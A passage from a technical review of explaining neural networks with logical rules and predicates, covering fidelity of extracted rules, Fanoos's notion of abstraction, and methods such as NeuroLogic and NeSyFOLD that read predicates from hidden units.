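| Diabetes, middle | 74.9% | 72.4% | 47.3% to 97.5% |
| Diabetes, tails | 69.2% | 69.8% | 39.0% to 99.4% |

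The breast cancer result for middle data is impressive, since one or two conditions reproduce 94.7% of the network's decisions. On the tails, the same rule sets are much more accurate than the network. Kodavanti and colleagues present this as an advantage, which it is for diagnosing patients, but it is a defect in a description of the network. The rules disagree with the network on at least a sixth of the patients in the tails, mostly where the network is wrong, so a doctor who reads them would overestimate the network.

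*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found another way that accuracy and fidelity can diverge. A linear model trained to imitate a network's house-price predictions matched the network about equally well in middle-income and high-income areas. But its errors on the true prices were larger than the network's in middle-income areas and smaller in high-income areas. A change in relative accuracy therefore doesn't show that fidelity has changed, so fidelity must be measured separately.

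*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from a type of network that classifies linked items, such as papers that cite each other. On one dataset, 31 rules matched the network's output for 99.9% of test items, and on another, 77 rules matched it for 90.7%.

Kodavanti and colleagues also tried their method with random inputs passed through the network instead of the patients' data. On middle breast cancer data, where the network makes no mistakes and accuracy therefore equals fidelity, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 92.7%. On heart disease data, it fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. Random inputs include combinations that no patient has, and rules that fit the network on those combinations can capture less of its behavior on real patients.

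### What each approach guarantees about unseen inputs

The braking network shows how a rule's fidelity depends on the samples. If all the recorded distances lie between 0.25 and 0.75, the car brakes hard in the recordings exactly when it is fast, so that rule has perfect fidelity however many recordings there are. But at distance 0.1 and speed 0.7, the car brakes hard without being fast. A sound answer from Fanoos to "When do you brake hard?" has to cover that input.

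Sampling can support a statistical guarantee if new inputs come from the same distribution. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, extracted trees from language models that fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's birth period, location and occupation. They calculate that if a tree with three tests disagrees with the model on at most 10 of 277 random sentences, its fidelity is at least 80%, with 90% confidence. The calculation allows for the fact that the program chose the tree to fit those same sentences. (The template allows only 360 sentences, so in this case the researchers could have checked them all.)

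For a rule set that is already fixed, the formula from Marzari's group gives a stronger result. If the rules match the network on all of 1,379 new random inputs, their fidelity is at least 99.5%, with 99.9% confidence. The remaining mismatches, up to 0.5% of inputs, could still all lie in one dangerous region of the input space.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that most simplified models only have to agree with the original on a finite set of examples. Agreement on every input is a much stronger requirement, which one method meets by converting a collection of decision trees into a single tree with identical outputs. For neural networks, Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a rule holds for all inputs of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. One counterexample refutes a rule, but every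 known method that can confirm any correct rule takes exponential time in the worst case.

Fanoos limits this drawback by keeping the boxes where it can't determine whether the behaviour occurs, so it guarantees only that the behaviour doesn't occur where no line of the explanation applies. A fitted rule set predicts a class for every input, which makes it more useful for forecasting what the network will do, but any single prediction may be wrong.

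The two approaches can also be combined. The networks in the *NeuroRule* experiments have only 48 hidden units, so a solver could probably check whether a rule with one or two conditions agrees with the network on all possible inputs. Each counterexample would be a set of measurements for which the rule and the network give different diagnoses.

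## What makes one predicate more abstract than another?

After each reply, a Fanoos user can ask for one that is "more abstract" or "less abstract". In the pendulum session, an answer shrank from 32 lines to three when the user asked for more abstraction. Whether the shorter answer is also more abstract depends on what "abstract" means, and the obvious criteria give conflicting results.

### Four criteria that disagree

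A predicate might count as more abstract if it covers more cases, mentions fewer variables, sits higher in a taxonomy, or strikes people as more abstract. These criteria often give the same ranking. For example, dropping "close" from "close and fast" leaves "fast", which covers more cases and mentions fewer variables, and most people would probably call it the more general description.

Four predicates for the braking network show how a predicate can be more abstract than another by one criterion and less abstract by a different one. The last column is only a guess at what most people would say.

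| Predicate | Test | Inputs covered | Variables | How abstract it sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at an odd speed | speed is outside 0.30 to 0.31 | 99% | 1 | hardly |
| Visible | distance is at most 0.8 | 80% | 1 | fairly |
| Close | distance is at most 0.25 | 25% | 1 | fairly |
| On a collision course | speed exceeds distance by at least 0.5 | 12.5% | 2 | very |

Coverage ranks the odd speed condition highest and "on a collision course" lowest, roughly the reverse of how abstract they sound. Counting variables also ranks "on a collision course" lowest, and it ranks the other three equally.

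A taxonomy could rank predicates sensibly, but someone has to write it, and taxonomies mix different relations. "Animal" is true of every dog because a dog is a kind of animal, but "car" is not true of any wheel, because a wheel is only part of a car. Bayani and Mitsch count both relations as abstractness, which they define broadly to include part-to-whole and, in general, subset relations.

These two relations can rank the same things in opposite orders. In an appendix, Bayani and Mitsch ask whether a chair is more or less abstract than its atoms, and whether it matters if we consider one atom or all of them. They suggest that the history of science supports one order, while a crude Platonism combined with part-to-whole relations supports the other. If abstractness means covering more cases, "made of atoms" is more abstract than "chair", because it is true of every chair and of many other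 things, but if wholes are more abstract than their parts, the chair is more abstract than its atoms. They leave the question open, and add that the example may be unfair because it compares different types of thing.

### A partial order with no definition

Bayani and Mitsch assume only that abstractness is a partial order. In a partial order, if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C, but some pairs may have no ranking. If we rank predicates by implication, "close" and "fast" are unranked because neither implies the other. A user who finds "close and fast" too detailed could therefore move up to either "close" or "fast", with no single correct choice. This is one reason to let users go back and try another option. Fanoos allows this by treating a series of requests as a path through a tree of possible replies, where the user can return to an earlier reply and take a different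 branch.

They decline to define the order, explaining that "we simply wish to utilize the fact of its existence". This is defensible for an interactive tool, because the program needs some way to move in the requested direction and the user can reject a reply that doesn't help. But without a definition, nobody can say which of two replies should have been more abstract, so it's difficult to test whether the program succeeds.

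### How box size changes the words

Fanoos does not record which predicates are abstract. When a user asks for more abstraction, Fanoos usually changes its settings, especially the stopping size, and recomputes the boxes.

Larger boxes lead to looser predicates because a predicate must be true throughout a box to describe it. Suppose the vocabulary contains "fast" (speed at least 0.75) and "brisk" (speed at least 0.5). Only "brisk" fits a box with speeds from 0.5 to 1. If Fanoos splits that box at a speed of 0.75, "fast" fits the upper part, and the specificity test will select it there. The definitions therefore make "brisk" more abstract than "fast", without a label on either.

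Fanoos can also merge boxes, which reduces their number with little or no increase in the inputs they cover, because only boxes that fit together exactly or with tiny mismatches can merge. For the question "When do you brake hard?", merging can reduce the 30 boxes produced at a stopping size of 0.125 to five. Raising the stopping size to 0.25 instead reduces the number to ten, but the answer then includes more situations in which the car doesn't brake hard. Finding the best way to merge is NP-hard, so Fanoos uses a greedy method here too.

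Whether a larger box gets a more abstract description depends on the vocabulary. If no named predicate fits the box, Fanoos uses a box-range predicate, which is the most concrete kind of description. A coarser setting also does not raise every part of an answer to the same level of abstraction. Bayani and Mitsch consider mixed levels an advantage, as in a sentence saying that one whole house and a six-metre patch on another need painting.

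An engineer who has a taxonomy could add it to Fanoos. Bayani and Mitsch chose not to, so they could use human labels as an independent check on the results.

### Learning which predicate to drop

Fanoos also has an optional operator that picks a predicate to remove and then writes the description again without it. It learns from the records of earlier exchanges, including those about other questions. Suppose the user has asked for more abstraction. For each named predicate in the current description, the operator does the following:

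1. It counts the trials, meaning past occasions when a user asked for more abstraction and the predicate then appeared fewer times in the next description.
2. It counts the successes, meaning trials after which the user either asked for less abstraction or stopped asking.
3. It chooses a predicate with an upper confidence bound algorithm, which favours a high success rate but adds a bonus for predicates with few trials.

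If a request for more abstraction is followed by a request for less, the first request counts as successful, because the second suggests that the description became more abstract, but too much so. The same applies when a request for less abstraction is followed by a request for more.

In a common version of the algorithm, a predicate with n trials and s successes scores s/n + √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of trials across all candidates. If "close" has 12 successes in 20 trials and "fast" has 2 in 4, their scores are about 1.16 and 1.76. The operator would drop "fast", despite its lower success rate, because four trials are too few to judge it.

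The records are noisy. A user may stop because the answer is good or because the session isn't helping, and both count as successes. When several predicates disappear from a description at once, each gets the credit. The operator also largely ignores context, so it can't learn that dropping "fast" helps only when "close" is present. Bayani and Mitsch left the operator off in their evaluation, so they tested only the box-based approach.

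### The labels and the simulated users

For the evaluation, Bayani and Mitsch used their own intuition to label each predicate "more abstract" (MA) or "less abstract" (LA). Fanoos had no access to the labels.

| | CPU-usage model | Pendulum controller |
|---|---|---|
| MA predicates | 20 | 15 |
| LA predicates | 40 | 63 |
| Share labelled MA | 33% | 19% |

The labels have only two levels, so they can't rank two predicates at the same level. Of the 3,003 possible pairs of pendulum predicates, 945 (31%) consist of one MA and one LA predicate and can therefore be ranked. For the CPU model, 45% of pairs can be ranked.

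A script ran each test session without human participants. It picked one of the two systems and a question type at random, then composed a question with up to four alternatives, each joining up to four predicates. Half of the possible scripts started with large boxes (a stopping size of 0.25 or 0.2) and requested less abstraction, then more. The others started with small boxes (0.125 or 0.1) and made the same requests in reverse order. Each of the more than 130 sessions included two requests, so each column of the next table summarises about 65 changes if the systems were picked equally often.

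The table gives the median change from one description to the next. Box volume is a fraction of the whole input space. The last two rows divide the number of distinct words with a given label by the number of basic predicates in the description.

| Median change | CPU, less abstract | CPU, more abstract | Pendulum, less abstract | Pendulum, more abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | +8,417.5 | −8,678 | +2 | −16 |
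| Median box volume | −0.003 | +0.003 | −0.004 | +0.004 |
| Alternatives joined by "or" | +7 | −7.5 | +2 | −2.5 |
| Alternatives containing "and" | +1 | −2 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Distinct named predicates | +1 | −1 | +1 | −4.5 |
| Box-range predicates | +2 | −2 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Uses of MA words | +3 | −3 | +24 | −20 |
| Uses of LA words | +20 | −21.5 | +68.5 | −86 |
| Distinct MA words | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1.5 |
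| Distinct LA words | +2 | −2 | +12 | −14 |
| Share of MA words | −0.018 | +0.014 | −0.75 | +0.771 |
| Share of LA words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What the numbers support

Requests for more abstraction produced larger boxes and shorter, simpler descriptions, and requests for less did the opposite. The box sizes are weak evidence, since Fanoos responds to a request by changing them. The columns are nearly symmetric, as expected, because the second request in every session reverses the first. The fall in box-range predicates is more informative, because it means that Fanoos could usually describe the larger boxes in words, without falling back on numbers.

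The descriptions changed in wording as well as length. Bayani and Mitsch measured this with the overlap coefficient, the number of predicates two descriptions share divided by the number in the smaller set. It equals 1 if one description only adds predicates to the other. The median was 0.5 to 0.71 for the CPU model and 0.25 for the pendulum. However, Fanoos makes some random choices when it splits boxes and breaks ties, so the wording can change even if the user requests no change. Repeating each question with the same settings would have shown how much of the change was due to chance.

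The labels are the only measure tied to human judgement, and their results are mixed. Uses of MA words went up when the script asked for *less* abstraction, because the descriptions got longer. Bayani and Mitsch point instead to the larger change in LA words, but both vocabularies contain more LA words to begin with. On the CPU model, uses of LA words changed about seven times as much as uses of MA words, although the vocabulary has only twice as many LA words, so Fanoos did seem to favour them. On the pendulum, uses of LA words changed 2.9 times as much in one direction and 4.3 times as much in the other, which is about what random selection would give, since that vocabulary has 4.2 times as many LA words. Counting each distinct word once gives a clearer effect on the pendulum, with ratios of 12 and about 9.

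Shares are a better measure because they account for the length of a description. If Fanoos chose words at random, a longer description would contain more MA and LA words, but their shares would stay the same. On the pendulum, the share of MA words moved by about three quarters in the requested direction. On the CPU model, it moved by less than two percentage points. The median change in the share of LA words was zero everywhere.

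The pendulum result doesn't necessarily mean that LA words replaced MA words, because adding box-range predicates, which have neither label, also lowers the MA share. If a description consists of one MA word and then gains three box-range predicates, its MA share falls from 1 to 0.25, a change of −0.75, even though no LA words were added.

Some of the medians are also hard to reconcile. Every named predicate has one of the two labels, so in any exchange the change in distinct named predicates must equal the sum of the changes in distinct MA and LA words. When the scripted request was for less abstraction on the pendulum, the median changes were 1 for all named predicates, but 1 and 12 for the two labels. Medians don't have to add up, but a gap this large suggests that the program counted labelled words at a different stage, perhaps before it removed redundant ones.

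Bayani and Mitsch stress that the abstractness of a description's parts need not determine that of the whole, so even perfect labels would be limited. For example, "visible or far" covers every input, while "visible and far" covers only 5% of them, much less than "close". The first two descriptions get the same label counts because they contain the same words.

Bayani and Mitsch conclude that the results give "solid support" to the claim that Fanoos can recover elements of a human notion of abstractness. The extended version of their paper adds that the label measures need caution. The conference version omits both that warning and the shares, the measure that barely changed for the CPU model. The evaluation shows that users can make descriptions coarser or finer on request. Whether people would call the coarser ones more abstract is still open, and could be tested by showing them pairs of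 replies and asking which is more abstract.

### Checking a model against a human hierarchy

The opposite approach starts with a ranking people have already agreed on and tests whether a model's behaviour fits it. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) do this with hierarchies such as WordNet, a database of English words that links specific terms to general ones. They assume that a model tends to confuse things it treats as similar, so a model that groups things as people do should confuse apples with other fruit more often than with motorcycles.

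The method works on any model that assigns probabilities to a list of possible answers:

1. It matches each answer to a concept in the hierarchy and gives the concept the answer's probability.
2. It adds the probabilities up the hierarchy, so that "flower" gets the total for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower.
3. It measures the uncertainty at each level by the entropy, H = −Σ v log v, where the v are the values of the concepts at that level. Entropy is zero if one concept has all the probability and highest if the probability is evenly spread.
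4. It subtracts the entropy at the higher level from the entropy at the lower one. The average difference over many inputs is the *abstraction match*.

Suppose an image model splits its probability 60/20/20 between three classes, which gives an entropy of 0.95 (using natural logarithms). If all three are kinds of tree, moving up a level gives "tree" a probability of 1, so the entropy drops to zero and the match is 0.95. The model's uncertainty is only about which kind of tree the image shows. If the classes belong to three different groups, the entropy stays at 0.95 and the match is zero. The model's top answer and its confidence are the same in both cases, so an ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish them.

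Boggust and colleagues applied this to a network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs in 100 classes, which its creators sorted into 20 groups of five. The network was right 67.7% of the time. It concentrated its probability on a single class or group in nearly half of its decisions, but in only 18% of its mistakes. In half of its mistakes, it spread the probability over at least four unrelated concepts. Most of its mistakes were therefore not confusions between classes that the dataset's creators had grouped together.

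The fit varied widely between groups. Moving up to "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty about pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, while moving up to groups such as "medium mammals" and "vehicles 2" removed much less. "Vehicles 2" is a poor test of the network, because CIFAR-100 has two vehicle groups only so that every group has exactly five members. The network also split its probability between shark, whale and dolphin in one case. This counts as a partial mismatch because the hierarchy puts sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals. But all three are large grey sea animals, and the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Under a hierarchy based on appearance, the same behaviour would have counted as good alignment.

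### Specific and general answers in language models

In a second study, Boggust and colleagues asked whether language models prefer specific or general answers. An existing test has the model fill in a fact, such as a person's occupation, and compares the probabilities of one specific and one general correct answer. Boggust and colleagues instead grouped the specific answer with everything below it in WordNet and compared that group with everything above it. They recorded how often the most probable word came from the specific group.

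| Model and task | One word against one word | Group against group |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, occupation | 72% | 82% |
| BERT-large, location | 42% | 97% |
| BERT-large, birthplace | 57% | 99.7% |
| GPT-2, occupation | 57% | 52% |
| GPT-2, location | 48% | 45% |
| GPT-2, birthplace | 60% | 98% |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that language models strongly prefer specific answers. The four BERT and RoBERTa models they tested did, but GPT-2 showed no clear preference on two of the three tasks. All of these models are old and small. Part of the preference may come from the WordNet hierarchy, whose general terms include words like "communicator" that people rarely use to state someone's profession.

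The sums were often more accurate than the top answer. When asked for the profession of the composer Push Button, one model wrongly ranked "photographer" first, but it assigned all of its probability to kinds of artist. A researcher who tried the method suggested giving the most specific answer whose total probability passes a threshold, in this case "artist". A program could then use the model's probabilities to choose a level of abstraction for each answer, whereas Fanoos changes the level only when the user asks.

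Boggust and colleagues also used the method to examine a dataset without a model. Four medical coding experts compared the diagnosis codes in 3,372 hospital notes with the official hierarchy of 21,116 codes. They found that hospitals used vague "unspecified" codes too often, a problem the World Health Organization had tried to reduce in the next edition. A mismatch can therefore reveal a fault in the human hierarchy as well as in a model or dataset.

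If a model is always confident and correct, the entropy is zero at every level, so the method cannot detect strange groupings of concepts. The method also uses outputs as a stand-in for what happens inside the model, and it treats membership as all or nothing. A wolf therefore belongs to "dog" as fully as a schnauzer does, although people regard wolves as poor examples of dogs. Only seven experts tried the method, and the study did not compare it with alternatives. The shark example matters most to the question of what makes a predicate abstract, because how the network was judged depended on which human hierarchy the researchers chose.

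### Abstraction as a choice of what to observe

Bayani and Mitsch refer readers to the philosopher Luciano Floridi for the ideas behind their notion of abstractness. His *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* makes this dependence on a choice explicit. Floridi defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables, rather than as a property of a single predicate. An observable is a variable together with its possible values and a statement of what it represents. A system's behaviour at a given level is a predicate that is true of exactly the combinations of values that can occur.

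The right level of abstraction depends on the purpose. A wine taster records acidity and colour, while a buyer records region and price, and neither level is more abstract than the other. In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, Floridi describes abstraction in computing as selecting information by deciding what needs to be observable.

Some levels form a hierarchy, which Floridi calls a nested gradient. For example, a traffic light's state can be described as one of three colours or as a wavelength. The colour level is more abstract because the emitted wavelength determines the colour, while a range of wavelengths can produce the same colour. In general, one level is more abstract than another if every detailed observation determines exactly one abstract observation, every abstract observation has at least one detailed counterpart, and whatever is true of the behaviour at the abstract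 level remains true at the detailed one.

The braking network fits this scheme. The detailed level has three numbers: distance, speed and braking force. The abstract level has three yes-or-no observables: close, fast and brakes hard. The numbers determine the answers, but the answers don't determine the numbers. Six of the eight possible combinations of answers occur. The other two are those in which a fast car doesn't brake hard, so the behaviour at the abstract level is exactly "if the car is fast, it brakes hard".

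Moving up a level loses information. A car that is close but not fast sometimes brakes hard and sometimes doesn't, and nothing at the abstract level explains the difference, even though the network is deterministic. Floridi gives the example of a chess game seen only by column, in which captures seem to happen at random. Some questions also can't be asked at the abstract level, such as whether braking exceeds speed, because that level has no observable for either quantity.

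This account handles the awkward cases better than coverage does. "Speed is outside 0.30 to 0.31" covers nearly everything, but checking it requires a fine-grained observable, so it belongs to a detailed level. "On a collision course" can't be worked out from "close" and "fast", or the reverse, so neither level ranks above the other. The arrangement of the atoms determines whether they form a chair, but many arrangements would form one, so with those observables the chair is more abstract. A different choice of observables could give a different answer.

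Floridi's third condition also suggests a check that is missing from the evaluation of Fanoos. If one reply is a more abstract version of another, the more detailed reply should imply the more abstract one. A solver could test this for every pair of replies, without labels or human judges. Some pairs would fail. For example, "speed at least 0.5" and "close, far or fast" are both sound answers to "When do you brake hard?", but a car at distance 0.5 and speed 0.6 satisfies only the first, and a car at distance 0.1 and speed 0.1 satisfies only the second. Neither reply implies the other, so neither is a more abstract version of the other, even if Fanoos prints one of them after a request for more abstraction.

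## Can predicates be read from the network's hidden units instead?

Fanoos starts with predicates that people supply and looks for where they hold in a network's behaviour. Other methods start with hidden predicates, which are conditions on the network's internal activations. Usually the condition is that a unit's activation passes a threshold. The network determines which hidden predicates are available, and someone has to work out what they mean.

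One of the braking network's hidden units happens to give a predicate with an everyday name. The unit h₁ is at least 0.5 exactly when the speed exceeds the distance by at least 0.5, which is the test for "on a collision course". The output is h₁ + h₂, so the car always brakes hard when this predicate is true. The condition h₂ ≥ 0.5 also guarantees hard braking, but it is true when speed and distance add up to at least 1.5, which no everyday word describes.

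### On-off patterns that guarantee an output

The simplest threshold is zero. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, call a ReLU unit "on" if its activation is above zero and "off" otherwise. A decision pattern fixes some units as on or off and leaves the rest unconstrained. The pattern is a precondition for an output if every input that produces it leads to that output.

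In the braking network, "both units off" is a precondition for not braking at all. It means that the speed is no greater than the distance and that the two add up to at most 1. No on-off pattern guarantees hard braking, though. For example, a distance of 0.5 and a speed of 0.6 turn both units on, but the force is only 0.2.

Gopinath and colleagues distinguish input properties from layer properties. An input property may fix a unit's status only if it also fixes the status of every unit that feeds into it. Each unit in the pattern is then either zero or a weighted sum of the inputs, so the pattern is equivalent to a list of linear inequalities. These define a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A layer property fixes the status of units in only one hidden layer. Many patterns in the earlier layers can lead to it, so it usually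 covers several convex regions.

Their example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each, which chooses between two classes. If the first unit of layer 1 is on and the second is off, then x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and the network always chooses class 1. This is an input property. The network also always chooses class 1 if the first unit of layer 2 is on and the second is off. This layer property covers more inputs. For example, it holds at (1, 0), where the input property doesn't because both units of layer 1 are on.

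To find an input property, the method records the status of every unit on one input. It then drops the requirement that units keep their recorded status, for as many units as it can, while a solver confirms that the guarantee still holds. To find layer properties, it records one layer's statuses on many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the output from them. The solver then tries to prove the branches that have no exceptions in the data.

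The researchers tried this on one of the ACAS Xu networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, using 384,221 recorded inputs. A single pattern in the fifth hidden layer covered 109,417 inputs, for which the network advised "clear of conflict". The researchers had to strengthen the pattern twice before the solver could prove a version of it, which took under five minutes. They also derived 3,600 input properties from the pattern and proved them all, but together these covered only 5,532 of the recorded inputs, or about 1.5 each. An engineer can read an input property as a region of distances, angles and speeds, but would need thousands of them to describe what one hidden-layer pattern covers.

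Layer properties are useful even if nobody can name them. One safety requirement for the network took 31 minutes to prove directly. Gopinath and colleagues split the proof in two, showing first that the relevant inputs all produce the layer-5 pattern and then that the pattern guarantees the right advice. The two parts took seven minutes in total. They had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 units, so the pattern helps a solver but explains little to a person.

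### Choosing thresholds from data

Gopinath and colleagues left thresholds above zero for future work. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, choose them from data. Their method, NeuroLogic, works on any layer of a network that sorts inputs into classes. For each unit and each class, it looks for the threshold t with the highest purity:

purity(t) = (share of the class's inputs with activation ≥ t) + (share of all other inputs with activation < t)

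Purity is 2 when the threshold perfectly separates the class's inputs from all others. It is 1 when the threshold is below every activation, because every input passes, whether or not it belongs to the class. For each class, NeuroLogic keeps the units with the highest purity as hidden predicates.

Suppose the class in the braking network is "brakes hard" and the inputs are spread evenly. With a threshold of 0.5 on h₁, 40% of the hard-braking inputs pass and no others do, so the purity is 1.4. Purity is highest at a threshold of 0.2, where 64% of the hard-braking inputs pass and about 83% of the others fail, which gives 1.47. But at 0.2 the predicate no longer means "on a collision course" or guarantees hard braking. For example, it is true at distance 0.1 and speed 0.4, where the force is only 0.3.

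### From patterns to a rule

NeuroLogic next records which combinations of predicates occur on the class's training examples. In the example that Geng and colleagues give, a class has four predicates, and five inputs produce the patterns 1111, 1110, 1110, 1101 and 1101, where 1 means true. There are three distinct patterns, and each becomes a clause:

- p₁ and p₂ and p₃ and p₄
- p₁ and p₂ and p₃ and not p₄
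- p₁ and p₂ and not p₃ and p₄

An input belongs to the class if it satisfies at least one clause. The rule simplifies to "p₁ and p₂, and at least one of p₃ and p₄". A new input with the pattern 1011 fails the rule because p₂ is false, even though it has as many true predicates as 1110, which passes.

This rule describes the class's own examples and may include predicates that don't help tell the classes apart, so NeuroLogic uses a decision tree to reduce the rule. If p₁ were true for every example of the class and false for all others, the tree would need only p₁.

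On the braking network, the predicates are h₁ ≥ 0.2 and h₂ ≥ 0.2. At least one is true whenever the car brakes hard, because two activations below 0.2 can't add up to 0.5. The recorded patterns therefore give the rule "brake hard if either predicate is true", which agrees with the network on 76% of inputs. When exactly one predicate is true, the car brakes hard only 49% of the time, so a tree that picks the most common outcome for each pattern would change the rule to "brake hard if both predicates are true". The new rule agrees with the network on 77% of inputs but misses 72% of the hard-braking ones.

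Both rules do much worse than "the car brakes hard exactly when it is fast", which agrees with the network on 93.75% of inputs although no unit represents "fast". The network adds the two activations, but a threshold discards their sizes. Larger networks have many more units to combine, which can make up for some of this loss. Still, a predicate from inside a network doesn't necessarily describe its behaviour better than one from outside.

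### How NeuroLogic compares with other rule extractors

Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with three other methods on small networks. C5.0 learns a decision tree from the inputs and the network's outputs. ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN extract rules from the hidden layers and rewrite those rules in terms of the inputs.

XOR is an artificial dataset with ten inputs between 0 and 1, where the label depends on whether the first two differ after rounding. MB-ER and MB-HIST contain data from breast cancer patients, and the tasks are to predict hormone-receptor status and tumour type, respectively. The task in MAGIC is to distinguish gamma rays from background particles in telescope data. The table gives accuracy, then fidelity, in percent.

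| Data | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXPLAIN | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 52.6 / 53.0 | 91.8 / 91.4 | 96.7 / 92.4 | 89.6 / 90.3 |
| MB-ER | 92.7 / 89.3 | 94.1 / 94.7 | 92.4 / 94.7 | 92.8 / 92.7 |
| MB-HIST | 87.9 / 89.3 | 88.9 / 89.4 | 89.4 / 89.1 | 90.7 / 92.0 |
| MAGIC | 82.8 / 85.4 | 84.6 / 87.4 | 84.4 / 91.5 | 84.6 / 90.8 |

XOR shows why using the hidden units can help. Neither of the two relevant inputs predicts the label on its own, so C5.0 has no useful first split and does little better than guessing. The hidden units already combine the inputs, and all three methods that use them reach over 90% fidelity.

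NeuroLogic has the highest fidelity only on MB-HIST, where class imbalance weakens the result. Only 8.7% of the patients in that dataset have the rarer tumour type, so a rule that always predicts the common type is 91.3% accurate, which is higher than any of the four methods. This rule would also have high fidelity if the network nearly always predicts the common type.

NeuroLogic's main advantages are speed (2.3 seconds on MB-HIST, against 285 for CGXPLAIN) and short rules. This table gives the number of clauses, followed by the reported average clause length.

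| Data | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXPLAIN | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 / 1 | 87.0 / 263.0 | 3.6 / 10.4 | 10.8 / 6.8 |
| MB-ER | 21.8 / 72.4 | 48.3 / 137.6 | 5.9 / 21.8 | 5.8 / 3.7 |
| MB-HIST | 12.8 / 35.2 | 30.0 / 74.7 | 5.2 / 27.8 | 3.6 / 2.7 |
| MAGIC | 57.8 / 208.7 | 392.2 / 1,513.4 | 7.4 / 11.6 | 6.0 / 3.6 |

Some of these lengths can't be averages per clause, as they are labeled. XOR has ten inputs, so a clause with an upper and a lower limit on each would have only 20 conditions, yet the average listed for ECLAIRE is 263. The figures for methods other than NeuroLogic probably count the conditions in the whole rule set. NeuroLogic's figure of 2.7 can't be such a total, because its 3.6 clauses must contain at least 3.6 conditions. If the other figures are totals, CGXPLAIN's clauses on MB-HIST have about 5.3 conditions each, and NeuroLogic's are about half as long rather than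 a tenth as long. Geng and colleagues mention that they used the CGXPLAIN paper's method and that earlier papers computed this measure in different ways.

### Rules for a language model

The other methods don't scale to language models, so Geng and colleagues tested only NeuroLogic on DistilBERT, a model with six layers and about 66 million weights. The copy they used had been trained to classify tweets as expressing anger, joy, optimism or sadness, and was right 80.59% of the time.

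Units in deeper layers separated the emotions better, with average purity rising from about 1.1 to 1.8. Accuracy rose from 38.9% for rules over the first layer to 62.8% for the third and 80.58% for the sixth. The sixth-layer rules have 114 clauses with four to six predicates each, and few predicates are negated. The five best predicates per class were often enough.

The accuracies of 80.58% and 80.59% are nearly identical, but they are consistent with a fidelity anywhere between 61% and almost 100%. The sixth layer is also the model's last, so these rules replace only the final step from its activations to an emotion. They don't explain how the six layers turn a tweet into those activations.

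### Naming a hidden predicate

A reader can't interpret a rule such as "units 122 and 344 are above their thresholds", so NeuroLogic grounds each predicate in the inputs in a separate step. For tables of numbers, it marks the class's examples on which the predicate is true and learns a formula or decision tree that separates them from the class's other examples.

Because this step uses examples from only one class, the resulting name can be wrong for inputs from other classes. For the predicate h₁ ≥ 0.2 in the braking network, with hard-braking inputs as the examples, the best tree with a single test checks whether the distance is at most 0.675. This test matches the predicate on 95% of those inputs, so an engineer might name the predicate "not far". On the other inputs, the match falls to 48%, no better than chance, because the unit compares speed with distance.

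For text, people supply a list of keywords and positions, such as "sad" near the end of a sentence. The program masks one word of a tweet at a time, and if a predicate in the rule changes from true to false, the masked word becomes part of the predicate's name. The change shows that the word mattered in that tweet, but the test can miss words. If a unit responds to either "sad" or "depressed" and a tweet contains both, masking only one may change nothing.

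In the first two layers, the main rule for sadness depended mostly on words like "the", "i" and "of". By the sixth layer, it depended on "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare". Used as a plain word list, the terms found this way detected sadness with an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for EmoLex, an existing emotion dictionary. That is clearly better, but still low compared with a model that classifies 80% of tweets correctly, so the names miss much of what the units respond to.

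The names don't always distinguish the units either. The five purest units in the sixth layer all indicate joy, and the program links all five to "laughter". Each link between a word and one of these units is based on at most three tweets.

Geng and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of grounding method open and call general grounding a challenge for the research community. Fanoos faced the same problem, but NeuroLogic starts from the hidden units. Someone must still supply a vocabulary and a test for each word, and NeuroLogic must then find a word for each unit, although a suitable one may not exist.

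### Rules over the kernels of an image network

Researchers can compare a unit's activation with labelled objects in an image. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) extracts rules from convolutional networks, whose kernels are small filters that scan the image for a pattern. Each kernel produces a map of how strongly its pattern appears in each place.

NeSyFOLD reduces the map to one number, its overall magnitude. The kernel counts as active if this number exceeds 0.6 times its average over the training images plus 0.7 times its standard deviation. A rule learner then finds rules with exceptions, such as "the image shows class 2 if kernel 54 is active and kernel 3 is not, unless exception 1 applies". Once the kernels are named, such a rule might be "the image shows a bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed".

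The naming program takes the ten images that activate a kernel most and compares the active area in each with outlines people have drawn around objects. It scores each object by the share of the active area that the object fills. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the kernel the name "cabinets, door". The score doesn't account for how much of the object lies outside the active area, so it can favour large objects that appear in most rooms.

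Fidelity fell sharply as the number of scene types grew.

| Images | Network accuracy | Fidelity of rules | Conditions in rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 types of scene | 97% | 93% | 28 |
| 3 types of scene (rooms) | 94% | 85% | 49 |
| 5 types of scene | 85% | 67% | 131 |
| 10 types of scene | 70% | 46% | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 418 |

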